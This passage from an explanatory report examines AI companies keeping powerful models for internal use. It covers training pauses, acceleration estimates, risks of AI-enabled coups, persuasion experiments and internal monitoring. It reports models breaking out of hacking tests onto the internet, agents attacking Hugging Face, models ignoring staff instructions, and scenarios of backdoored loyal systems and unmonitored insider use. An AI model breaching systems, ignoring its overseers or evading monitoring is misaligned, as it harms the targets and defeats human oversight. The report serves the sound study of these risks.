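Both companies did more than stop individual tests. In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. On 26 August, OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run, and it had moved staff to security and safety work. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, partly to check the new safeguards, and some research resumed under tighter controls. OpenAI said the work had delayed its frontier research at significant cost.

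Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July, the day it found signs that its models had reached the internet. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-written summary, also mentions a temporary halt in AI training, but it omits how long the halt lasted and makes it sound broader than it was. In its August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic described a pause of several weeks in higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the settings in which models practise tasks. In mid-August, Axios reported that the company was not slowing development broadly.

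These measures show that a developer can interrupt valuable work when it sees a serious danger, but they are weaker evidence that it will do so before anyone is harmed. OpenAI's August pause followed an attack on another company, and Anthropic looked for its own breaches only after OpenAI disclosed that attack. The pauses also dealt mainly with training and testing, but an agent that already has wide permissions in everyday work can do damage even when the company isn't training anything.

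### When caution should limit the company's own use

How far a company should limit its own use of a model depends on why it is withholding it. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview mainly because outsiders might use it to attack software. Giving the model to a small number of trusted employees creates less of that danger, although an employee could still misuse it. When the main concern is misuse by outsiders, a company can reasonably keep using a model it refuses to sell, provided it controls access and protects the weights.

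Restricting a model to internal use may not make it safe if the developer cannot reliably control it. In November, employees of Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills that this was true of some unreleased models. Such a model may ignore instructions from staff as readily as those from customers, and staff may have given it access to more important systems. A company that considers the model too dangerous to sell has the same reason to keep it away from sensitive work, especially training its successor.

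Researchers have to run a model to find out what is wrong with it and how to make it safer, but they can test it on isolated computers with no access to live systems and monitor it as it runs. Stix and colleagues recommend testing for scheming before any internal use, then giving employees different levels of access according to what their work requires. They also propose a dedicated internal board to oversee these decisions.

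Such limits would slow the company down, because it would have to give up some of the model's most useful work. But if the company cannot yet trust the model with its code or training data, keeping the model off the market does not justify giving it that access internally.

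## What research and commercial advantage does exclusive use bring?

A withheld model is most valuable to its owner in the jobs where an unreliable model would be most dangerous, such as writing the company's code and helping to train the next model. A model that is good at AI research helps its owner build a better one sooner, and the better one speeds up work on the next. If nobody else can use the model, only its owner gets this speed-up.

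Selling access to a model also helps the developer's rivals. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic expected major technology companies, including some other frontier AI developers, to make substantial use of Claude Opus 4.6. Stix and colleagues see strong incentives for companies to keep their best models internal instead. Research talent is an AI company's scarcest resource, and an internal model can do part of the researchers' work out of competitors' view.

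### How fast a lead can grow

A simple formula gives a sense of what this is worth:

lead after t months = starting lead + (s − 1)t − leakage

Here s is the developer's research speed relative to its rivals', so s = 2 means that it makes two months of their progress every month. Over t months, the developer makes s × t months of progress at the rivals' pace and the rivals make t, so its lead grows by (s − 1) × t months. Leakage, measured in the same unit, is the part of the developer's progress that still reaches the rivals, for example through published papers or employees who change jobs.

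Suppose a developer starts three months ahead and keeps its best model to itself for six months. The numbers below are illustrations, not estimates.

| Research speed relative to rivals (s) | Lead after six months, no leakage | Lead after six months, three months of leakage |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 4.2 months | 1.2 months |
| 2 | 9 months | 6 months |

At the lower speed, the developer gains only 1.2 months in half a year, so three months of leakage shrinks its lead. At the higher speed, the lead doubles despite the same leakage. A company with a modest speed-up therefore gets little from withholding its model unless it can also keep its methods secret.

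Because s is relative, a company can speed up a great deal without gaining on a rival that speeds up equally. If two companies both double their research speed with models of their own, s is 1 and the lead between them stays the same, though both pull away from companies without such models. Only part of the speed-up comes from exclusivity. Suppose the withheld model doubles its owner's speed, while the best model on sale would let any rival work 1.6 times as fast. Then s is 2 divided by 1.6, or 1.25, and over six months exclusive use adds a month and a half to the lead.

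The formula also treats s as constant. If each new model is better at research than the last, s rises over time and the lead grows faster than the table shows.

### Could the loop keep accelerating by itself?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, worked out when such a loop would keep accelerating without more staff or chips. Their model starts with algorithmic efficiency, which rises when a developer needs less computing power to train a model of a given ability. Higher efficiency produces more capable models, which help researchers find further gains in efficiency. Past discoveries also directly make new ones easier or harder to find.

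The economists measure each link by its elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1%. In their basic model, the acceleration sustains itself if

(effect of past discoveries on new ones) + (effect of capability on new discoveries) × (effect of efficiency on capability) > 1

Suppose, using invented values, that a 1% gain in efficiency raises capability by 0.5%, and a 1% gain in capability raises the rate of discovery by 0.8%. The loop through AI then contributes 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. If past discoveries contribute another 0.3, the total is 0.7, and growth slows unless the company adds researchers or computing power. If AI were twice as useful to researchers, the total would be 1.1, and growth would speed up without those additions.

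Cunningham and colleagues then made a rough estimate from real data, measuring capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They calculated that the loop would sustain itself if each extra point raised research productivity by at least 15%. Based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they put the actual figure at about 9% since coding agents appeared. They think it has been rising and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Until the figure reaches 15%, a company with an excellent private model still has to keep buying computing power to maintain its pace.

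Shortages of researchers, data or computing power for experiments could also weaken the loop. At Anthropic, human code review became the constraint as Claude wrote more of the code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. This is an example of Amdahl's law, by which the slower parts of a process limit the gain from speeding up one part. If AI made staff 12 times faster at half their work and no faster at the other half, the work would still take 54% of the original time.

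*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) emphasises that delay also matters. A better model takes time to make researchers more productive, and the rest of the development process may reduce the gain. If each round of using a model to develop a better one took three months, a company that withheld a model for six months would complete only two rounds in that time.

The loop may also improve only some abilities. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities that help with AI research from broad ones that matter to the wider economy. Models might improve quickly at tasks whose results a computer can check, such as making code run faster, and much more slowly at other work. A company could then be far ahead in building AI but only slightly ahead in most of what its customers pay for.

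### What Anthropic's figures show

Most of the detailed evidence on actual speed-ups comes from Anthropic. As the company wrote in *When AI builds itself*, public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development, so outsiders depend on what a developer measures or allows others to measure.

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. The index uses a scale devised by Epoch AI, which Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes as running from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where the AI works with no human in the loop. At AL4, Claude "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and had not reached AL5 in any of the work measured. About 30,000 agents were working at any one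 time on the company's most-used internal platform.

Anthropic compiled these figures itself from Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledged the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to judge work done by AI. The index also measures who does the work, not how fast it goes, so Claude could lead a quarter of all tasks and save little time if those tasks were the easy ones.

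METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates speed more directly. METR's researchers spent about 11 weeks with internal data and interviewed staff. In passages quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, they estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, the rate since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier one (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

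METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), but called that share very uncertain. If 80% is right, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. METR also warned that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check. It added that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow.

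The result depends partly on models that the public cannot use. Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 put the acceleration at 1.7, and METR got a higher figure because it included newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, Models 2, 3 and 4, which finished training between July and October. In informal polls, staff who used the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive as without AI, double what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered quickly and one employee's gain does not carry over to the whole company.

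METR (2026) had also objected to a staff survey in May, when it found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its own conclusions about automated research, partly because of the survey's sample size and how Anthropic framed its questions. By November, METR had seen both the public August report and a private version. It said that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. A competitor or regulator relying on the public report would have underestimated how much Anthropic's AI development was accelerating.

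Anthropic's position on whether it had met a threshold in its own safety policy changed within weeks. The threshold is AI-assisted research that doubles the pace at which capabilities improve. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the company's statements. In an amended prospectus for its share offering, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, it said that this model had probably not met it. The next day, in a second amendment to the prospectus, it said that the company had met the threshold, basing this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

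Zinner notes that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the company's research as a whole. But Anthropic can no longer be cited as saying that its research has sped up less than twofold. Even a doubling is not the self-sustaining acceleration that Cunningham and colleagues describe, because a company could double its pace once and then stay there. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, though it was not confident.

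METR compared Anthropic with its own past, not with its rivals, so none of these figures can be used directly as s in the formula. If OpenAI had become 1.6 times as fast over the same period, s would be about 1.2, as in the first row of the table. If OpenAI had not sped up at all, s would be 1.9, close to the second row. The second assumption seems unlikely, because OpenAI is working on its own AI researcher.

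### How secure is the lead?

Among released models, leads have been narrow. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives March 2026 scores from Arena, a leaderboard on which people vote between different models' answers. Anthropic's best model scored 1,503, xAI's 1,495, Google's 1,494 and OpenAI's 1,481. The scores work like chess ratings, so a gap of 22 points means voters would prefer Anthropic's model to OpenAI's about 53% of the time. With a margin that small, a single release can put another company in front. In hacking, GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview's first result on AISI's network attack test within weeks.

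The mathematical results announced that autumn give some idea of who has the best unreleased model, which such rankings cannot show. On 6 October, OpenAI announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a step towards the full Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge announced his proof of the full hypothesis 45 days later. On the same day, he and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University presented a result on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns fluid flow. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* describes this result as stronger than the one OpenAI had released in September.

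People chose the problems and guided at least some of the work, so this was not a direct comparison of the two models. Still, it suggests that neither company was far ahead of the other in mathematics, while few people elsewhere had anything similar to work with. Exclusive use may give Anthropic and OpenAI less advantage over each other than over universities and smaller firms.

Developers can also protect a lead by keeping a model from outsiders, who then cannot copy it through distillation, and by saying less about their methods. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from METR's report, and it cut most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR, Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts in a statement printed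 in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that the causes of the faster development were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them could show others how to go faster, which would make the risks worse.

McCandlish's safety argument is reasonable if faster progress is dangerous. But the cuts also protect Anthropic's lead, and he acknowledged that they make METR's work harder to check.

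### Mathematics and scientific credit

Some of the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI published in October have been checked more thoroughly than others. OpenAI supplied many with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step, but warned that results without such proofs could contain errors, so the manuscripts can't all be counted as established theorems. According to Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics*, in late November mathematicians still had thousands of pages of AI-generated proofs from OpenAI and others to work through.

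The Riemann proof has had a much stricter check. Alpöge released it as about 17 million lines of Lean code. The Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative, which support Lean and its main mathematics library, certified the proof of the classical hypothesis on 21 November, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved the right statement, and separate programs then checked the proof itself. Understanding AI explains that the proof could be wrong only if all the checking programs had unnoticed bugs. Alpöge also claims to have proved a more general version of the hypothesis, but the certificate did not cover it.

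According to the Oxford mathematician James Maynard, a computer has certified Alpöge's proof, but no person yet fully understands it. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a solution but has not decided whether to pay him. Its president said the rules predate AI. Alpöge says he steered the project towards a promising approach, and Claude then made advances that went beyond his command of some of the mathematics.

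On the same day, a rival proof by Alessandro Masullo became public. He had worked on it without AI for nearly 12 years and had shared it with other mathematicians months earlier, but the 900-page draft was incomplete. Masullo's former adviser, Brian Conrad, thought the draft credible and criticised Alpöge for releasing a proof without fully understanding it, according to *Century-old maths riddle on prime numbers 'solved' with AI, claims Anthropic mathematician* (2026). If Masullo's argument holds, he will have been beaten to a certified proof by someone using a tool available only inside Anthropic.

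Anthropic also gained from the publicity. It had first sold shares to the public on 19 November, the day before the announcement. Whether or not Anthropic planned the timing, the unreleased model showed new shareholders what the company could do.

The theorem is now public, and other mathematicians can check it and build on it without access to Claude. Results in most other fields are harder to check. If a company used a withheld model to design a drug or a new training method, outsiders would need experiments to test whether it worked. To test a claim about the model's own abilities, they might need access to the model.

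The proof is weaker evidence of Anthropic's lead in AI research. Understanding AI notes that such a result resembles the mathematical optimisation used to improve AI models, so faster progress could follow. But these abilities may not extend far beyond mathematics and code.

### Selling the model or using the computers

A company that keeps its best model off the market gives up revenue, which could eventually slow its research. Cunningham and colleagues include a second loop in their analysis, in which better models bring in revenue that pays for more chips and data, which in turn produce better models. Withholding a model weakens this loop, and they estimate that AI is not yet useful enough to sustain the acceleration by itself.

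But computing power is scarce, and a chip cannot serve a customer and run an experiment at the same time. Suppose, for illustration, that an hour of computing costs a company $4 and a customer would pay $10 for it. Selling the hour brings in enough to buy two and a half hours later, so using it for research is better only if the findings are worth more than those two and a half hours. A discovery that halved the cost of training would easily be worth it to a company with a large training budget, but an hour of routine coding help might not be.

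A company that withholds its newest model can also keep selling older ones, so it loses only the extra income the new model would have earned. That loss is small while rivals have nothing better on sale. Once a rival releases a stronger model, customers can leave, and many could probably find a suitable alternative, given the narrow gaps between models' scores on Arena.

A company loses least by withholding a model when its rivals do the same. If Anthropic and OpenAI both reserved future models for internal use, as employees at both have discussed, neither would lose customers to the other's new models, and both would keep the research benefit. The arrangement would be less stable if Google or a Chinese developer kept releasing stronger models.

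Investors can fund a company in place of customers for a while, though they will presumably want revenue eventually. Anthropic's November share sale, the largest in history according to Hindustan Times, gave the company money for computing power whether or not it released its newest models.

A company might also say that it reserves computing power for internal use to make AI safer. Anthropic's own figures for one week in July show that about 6% of its computing power for AI research and development went to safety work. For research that AI itself carried out, the share was about 12%. Business Today reports that Anthropic calls these estimates conservative and notes that some safety research depends more on people than on computing. Even so, most of the computing power for research that week went to other work.

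### Competing with customers

A developer could also use a withheld model to enter other businesses. If it sold only products built with the model, an idea that Mills reported, customers would get some of the benefit without direct access. But a software firm that now builds its products on Claude could then have to compete with its supplier, which would be using a better model than any the firm could rent.

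Exclusive use would be even more valuable in financial trading. A share-price forecast is worth most to a trader when nobody else has it, so a company that sold access to a good forecasting model would give up much of the profit from trading on its forecasts. By contrast, a company can sell the same software tool to thousands of firms and still profit from each.

METR's investigation does not show whether any developer does these things, because it measured the pace of research, not how Anthropic might profit from its models in other markets. Anthropic has described using Model 2 for coding and data generation. A lead in those areas may not carry over to trading or drug development, where results take longer to check and a company may also need customers, licences or laboratories it lacks.

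## Could exclusive use give a company's leaders political power?

A company far ahead of its rivals still has to obey the law and needs employees, suppliers and officials to cooperate. Some researchers worry that a sufficiently capable model, used only by a few people, would weaken both constraints.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set out this worry in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report from the research organisation Forethought. People who seize power illegally have always needed others to help them, such as soldiers to obey orders, officials to run ministries and workers to operate power stations. A plot fails if enough of these people refuse or warn others. The report argues that AI systems able to do the same work would remove this obstacle, so that a very small group, or even one person, could take over an established democracy.

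In their account, the risk of a coup grows if political or military leaders replace their staff with AI systems that obey only them. It also grows if the people running an AI company secretly train a system to serve them, and an army installs it because it has passed the security tests. The third danger is exclusive access, which could give a few people at a company or in government abilities in weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking that nobody else can match. They could use these abilities to accumulate power until a coup became possible. Withholding a model matters mainly for this third danger, since a company that sells to everyone could still supply an army with disloyal systems.

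The argument is about AI that is better than people at most kinds of work. Mills reported in November 2026 that the companies' internal models had not yet reached that level, though recent breakthroughs had shocked researchers.

### A concentration of power that nobody notices

Stix and colleagues describe a scenario in which a company's models become good enough to improve their own successors, and each generation arrives faster than the last. If the gains come from better software, the company doesn't need new data centres, so outsiders who watch for construction or chip purchases see nothing unusual. An executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to the newest model. They use it at first for company business, then gradually for their own purposes. Corporate wrongdoing normally needs subordinates and leaves documents, but here the model plans the operation, looks for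 people's psychological weaknesses and writes the persuasive messages.

Much else would have to be true for this to end in a coup. For example, the armed forces might have to rely heavily on AI, so that the group could hack into automated weapons or exploit systems that follow illegal orders. Stix and colleagues present the scenario as an illustration, not a forecast.

Their assumption that nobody outside would notice looks doubtful at present. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a company would still have to keep buying computing power, which outsiders can watch for, and METR has measured the faster pace at Anthropic from the inside. But METR depended on Anthropic for access and for permission to publish its evidence.

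In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei listed AI companies among the actors who might use AI to seize power, after several kinds of state. He pointed out that they control large data centres, know best how to use frontier models and sometimes reach many millions of people a day. He added that they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, and that much of what they would need to do to seize power would be illegal or look very suspicious. He suggested that companies publicly promise not to let any individual use large amounts of computing power without accountability.

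This fear predates today's models. In 2017 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, warned Elon Musk by email that the company structure they were negotiating could give Musk absolute control over a future human-level AI. The email became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

### Strategic advice

If a model planned better than any human adviser, it could help its owner decide which official to approach, choose when to announce a result or predict how a rival would respond. There is little public evidence that any model can plan this well. Stix and colleagues treat superhuman strategy as hypothetical. Their closest real example is a remark by Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, that he now thinks with AI and works with his colleagues. He may find the advice useful, but his remark doesn't show that it is better than a good human adviser's.

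Political plans are hard to test because each situation arises only once, results may take months to appear, and nobody can be sure what would have happened otherwise. A model's success in mathematics and coding is therefore a poor guide to its political judgement. If a withheld model became very good at strategy, outsiders would have trouble noticing, because a leader could ask it for advice without breaking the law or accessing anyone else's computers.

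### Persuasion and lobbying

Researchers have measured persuasion much more carefully. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a statement about British policy from 0 to 100. They then discussed it by text with an AI model or a human persuader, typically for 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the change in these ratings with the change among people who had chatted with an AI model about something unrelated.

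The human persuaders included the most successful tenth of 1,154 online workers in a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers with a median of about 10,000 past conversations, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
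|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The AI models therefore moved people by about 13 points. Forty-three of the debaters came back for coaching with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. They still finished 4.1 points behind. The gap disappeared only when the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' message length and writing speed. Without that limit, it replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. Conversations with more factual claims changed more minds, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones.

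In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the unrelated chat, AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by about 7 pence, although their firm had collected money for that charity for years.

Most of these effects faded. Five to ten months later, AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. The participants had also agreed to take part in a paid study, whereas a campaign would struggle to get 14 minutes of attention from most voters. An experienced legislator who hears from both sides may also be harder to persuade.

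The experiments also can't show what exclusive use would add, because they used publicly available models, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. If AI persuades mainly by supplying a lot of information quickly, a stronger withheld model might not be much more persuasive, since public models already write faster than anyone can read.

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest two ways in which persuasive AI could concentrate power. Rich organisations could get the best systems and use them against poorer opponents. Or, even if everyone has equal access, the companies that build the systems could tilt a debate by choosing which positions their models will argue for. A company gains this second kind of influence by releasing a model widely, so persuasion is not a clear argument against release. But outsiders can more easily catch a company tilting a public model. Stix and colleagues mention reports,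 apparently confirmed by an xAI engineer, that the company once instructed its Grok 3 model to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. The public could question Grok 3 about its answers, but nobody outside a company could question a withheld model that wrote the company's lobbying material.

### Hacking

The evidence is strongest for hacking, where both Anthropic and outsiders have tested a model that was being withheld. On the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the journalist Kelsey Piper said that a private company now had "incredibly powerful zero-day exploits of almost every software project you've heard of". Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* quoted her and agreed that the situation centralised power. Its author disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic.

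Piper's wording goes a little further than Anthropic's claim of thousands of serious flaws and working exploits for many of them. Even so, probably few organisations outside governments have held anything comparable. Stix and colleagues worry about companies acquiring such abilities without the democratic checks that are supposed to restrain a state.

Anthropic reduces this power whenever it reports a flaw and somebody fixes it, but the fixes have been slow. An employee who could read all the reports of unpatched flaws would know of many real weaknesses in software that other people use.

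There is no public evidence that anyone at Anthropic has exploited exclusive access to its models. The known break-ins by developers' models in 2026 began as tests, and nobody at the companies ordered an attack on a real target. The break-ins are still relevant because they took place on the developers' own computers and the developers did not notice in time. An insider trying to hide a similar operation might have gone unnoticed for even longer.

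### Governments that depend on the company

A company could also gain political power without trying to. Stix and colleagues suggest that a government might come to need a company's AI for critical work, or that officials might start relying on advice from an internal model that nobody else could consult. Whoever controlled the model would then influence public decisions without being elected.

Early in 2026, Anthropic refused to change its contract with the Pentagon to permit mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. According to Platformer, the US government then tried to declare the company a supply chain risk, and as of April a judge had blocked the designation while the case continued. The government was willing to cut off Anthropic, so it cannot have thought itself helpless without the company. But Anthropic had still tried to limit how the military could use its model.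 Many people would support those limits, but another company might choose worse ones.

This dispute was about a product the government was already using. Exclusive use would make the government dependent in a different way, because officials could ask for the best model's answers but could not run it themselves to check them. They might even depend on the company to tell them how dangerous the model was. Anthropic told Platformer that it had briefed senior US officials on Mythos's abilities and offered to help the government evaluate it, but it was unclear whether the government had accepted. Independent testing, such as AISI's in Britain, reduces that dependence.

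### Where ordinary advantage ends

Companies routinely use private tools to outdo their competitors, and they also lobby governments. Suppose a company uses a withheld model in three different ways.

In one project, the model rewrites the software behind the company's coding assistant to halve its running cost. Rivals lose customers and may think it unfair that they can't rent the same model. But customers can compare the products and leave if a better one appears, and a competition authority can investigate if the company becomes dominant.

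The company also wants to defeat a bill that would make it disclose its unreleased models. The model reads every speech and vote by 200 legislators, then writes each one a briefing with the arguments most likely to change that person's mind. Human lobbyists do this for a few legislators at a time. If the company signs the briefings and declares its lobbying as the law requires, the legislators know who is trying to persuade them and can ask the other side for a reply. This use is still worrying because opponents could not produce nearly as much material, and the company would be using the model to stop outsiders from learning about it. It would no longer be ordinary lobbying if the company sent the briefings in the names of invented citizens or filled them with claims it knew to be false.

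Finally, the model finds a way into a regulator's network and reads the investigators' emails. The company leaks a misleading selection to discredit the official in charge, or it uses a similar break-in to corrupt a rival's training data. These attacks might earn less money than the cheaper coding assistant, but they are illegitimate because they rely on intrusion and deceit and disable people who could have checked or competed with the company. They are also secret, so the regulator cannot answer them or appeal against them.

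Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes how the company's models should behave, suggests similar tests of whether power is legitimate: whether people gain it through a process widely seen as fair, whether others can still check or undo it, and whether those people act openly. The coding assistant easily passes all three tests, and the attack on the regulator fails all three. Signed lobbying mostly passes, though a successful campaign against disclosure would leave outsiders less able to check the company.

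Breaking into a regulator's network is a crime with any tool, but exclusive use of a model makes such an attack easier to carry out and harder to trace, because investigators cannot study the model used. A company can also gain political power through a series of legal steps, for instance by spending the profits from a private model on lobbying to keep it private. A company has most clearly gone beyond ordinary advantage when it starts taking away other people's ability to find out what it is doing or to oppose it.

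### What employees could see

If a company's leaders misused a withheld model, the first warning might come from an employee. Few employees would see the whole plan, but some could see the conditions that made it possible.

Stix and colleagues distinguish between giving the whole company access to a model, giving it to selected teams and giving it to a few leaders. In the extreme case, only the chief executive has access, and even the board does not. Researchers would notice if they lost access to a model that executives still used. Staff might also know who can change the model's standing instructions. Stix and colleagues warn that an employee with that power could tell the model always to act in the employee's own interest.

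Engineers who run the monitoring systems can see which accounts and computers those systems leave out. According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI has introduced a system called Control Room that tracks the computing jobs models run inside the company and can stop dangerous ones. Such records could also reveal a large job that nobody can explain, unless leaders can exempt their own work. But gaps in monitoring often have innocent causes, as the one affecting Anthropic's contractors did, and a deliberate gap might look much the same.

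Safety staff may find that they can't examine a particular model, or that nobody will tell them why a project uses so much computing power. This could be an important warning, but AI companies also have good reasons to limit what each employee can access. Fewer people can then leak a training method to a rival, steal the weights or learn how to make a dangerous virus.

The same compartments would make the attack on the regulator hard to recognise. A security engineer sees an approved exemption from logging. The person who allocates computing power sees a big job labelled as defensive research. A manager tells a safety researcher that only five people may use the newest model because it is so dangerous. All three explanations could be true at a company that tests how well its models can hack. Confidentiality rules discourage the three employees from comparing what they know, and the safety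 researcher may be especially reluctant to challenge a restriction that sounds cautious.

Employees can ask whether the restriction fits its stated purpose. If a model is too dangerous for most of the company to use, safety staff should be among the people studying it, and executives' use should be logged. It is hard to see how safety could justify shutting out the safety team while leaders use the model without logs. Rules on access and logging, and protection for staff who report problems, would make this easier to spot.

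### Could states, rivals or staff prevent it?

A company that openly defied its government would probably lose, because the state has courts, police and armies, and the company depends on data centres at known addresses that need a great deal of electricity. The Pentagon dispute suggests that officials are willing to put pressure on a leading developer, although a court can restrain them. But a government can only act on what it knows, so its power is a much better defence against open defiance than against secret influence.

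Government pressure could also make the problem worse. Davidson and his co-authors worry about heads of state and military leaders as well as company executives. If officials forced a company to hand over a withheld model and then kept it for themselves, a small group would still have exclusive use of it, and that group would also have the powers of a state.

Winning over legislators or making a ministry dependent on a company usually takes longer than a lead of weeks or a few months, and by then rivals may have a similar model. A short lead is more useful for hacking, which can be quick. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face within three days. A short lead could also matter just before an election, because a campaign only needs people to stay persuaded until they vote. But once rivals caught up, the company would need some other source of power to keep what it had gained.

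Employees are still a serious obstacle. Mills's sources described debates that the companies had not made public, and researchers told her they feared executives would put profit before safety, so leaders evidently cannot count on silence. But many colleagues could see the problem these people described, and a secret project with five members would have far fewer potential witnesses.

Refusal by employees also matters less as AI does more of the work. Claude led only about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research in August, so the company's leaders still need their staff, and a large group of employees could halt most projects by stopping work. If Claude's share rises far enough, employees will lose much of that power, a change Davidson and his co-authors warn about.

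Models could take over part of this role by refusing harmful orders. Anthropic's constitution tells Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately, as a soldier or an employee might. But a leader with access to a helpful-only version could use that instead. Ordinary models may also not refuse reliably, since only some of OpenAI's agents declined to join the attack on Hugging Face.

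## Is limited or gradual release better than internal use alone?

If a company uses a model only internally, outsiders cannot directly misuse it or benefit from it. Developers have tried three ways of giving more people access. All three leave the model on the developer's computers, so theft and internal accidents remain possible. The table shows how the three differ.

| Arrangement | Danger it adds | Who gains first | Who goes without | Who decides |
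|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual general release | Misuse by customers | Anyone who can pay | People who cannot pay | The developer, at each step |
| Partner access | Leaks and misuse by partners | Chosen organisations and their users | Organisations the developer did not choose | The developer, increasingly with the US government |
| Safeguarded version | Customers who get past the safeguards | Most customers | People whose legitimate work the safeguards block | The developer, though the US government has intervened |

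### Gradual release and the opposite plan

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued for gradual release in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a 2023 essay on the company's website. He wrote that releasing a series of models, each somewhat stronger than the last, gives people and governments time to see what the technology does, adapt the economy and write rules while mistakes still do little harm. The developer also learns, because customers find faults and uses that its staff missed. Altman added that OpenAI would change course if the dangers of release, such as helping malicious users, came to outweigh the benefits.

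OpenAI released GPT-2 gradually in 2019, publishing four sizes of the model over nine months, starting with the smallest. Before releasing the largest, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. But GPT-2 could do little harm, so its release is weak evidence about gradually releasing a model that can break into computers.

The argument also depends on each step being small. Suppose a company's best model improves by ten points on some scale every four months. If the company keeps its models internal for a year and then releases the newest, the public has to adjust to thirty points at once instead of ten at a time. A single new model can also be a large step, as Mythos Preview was in writing exploits.

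People learn about some dangers only when somebody gets hurt. The hacker who used Claude and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies showed developers a weakness in their safeguards. A society can recover from many harms of that size and improve its defences afterwards, but a pandemic would do too much damage to be an acceptable way to learn.

Ilya Sutskever chose the opposite plan when he co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024, after leaving OpenAI. The company would release a single product at the end, and the founders said this business model would protect their work from short-term commercial pressure. A company with nothing to sell has no reason to rush out a model because a rival has launched one. But it also has no customers to find its mistakes, and the public's first experience of its technology would be with the most powerful version.

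Sutskever partly moved away from this plan in a November 2025 interview on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. He still saw value in staying out of the daily competition between AI companies, but he now thought it more important to release AI gradually and in advance, because people struggle to imagine systems that don't exist yet. He expected that once people saw powerful AI, companies would become more careful and governments would want to act. He also said the plan might change if superintelligence took a long time to build, and that even under the original plan the company would release its product in stages.

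Patel suggested that engineers made aircraft and Linux safer largely by fixing what went wrong in use. This is a good reason to expect public use to reveal faults that a laboratory misses. But testers can also learn what a model can do without a general release. AISI learned a good deal about Mythos Preview's hacking abilities while the public had no access to it.

### Who got into Project Glasswing

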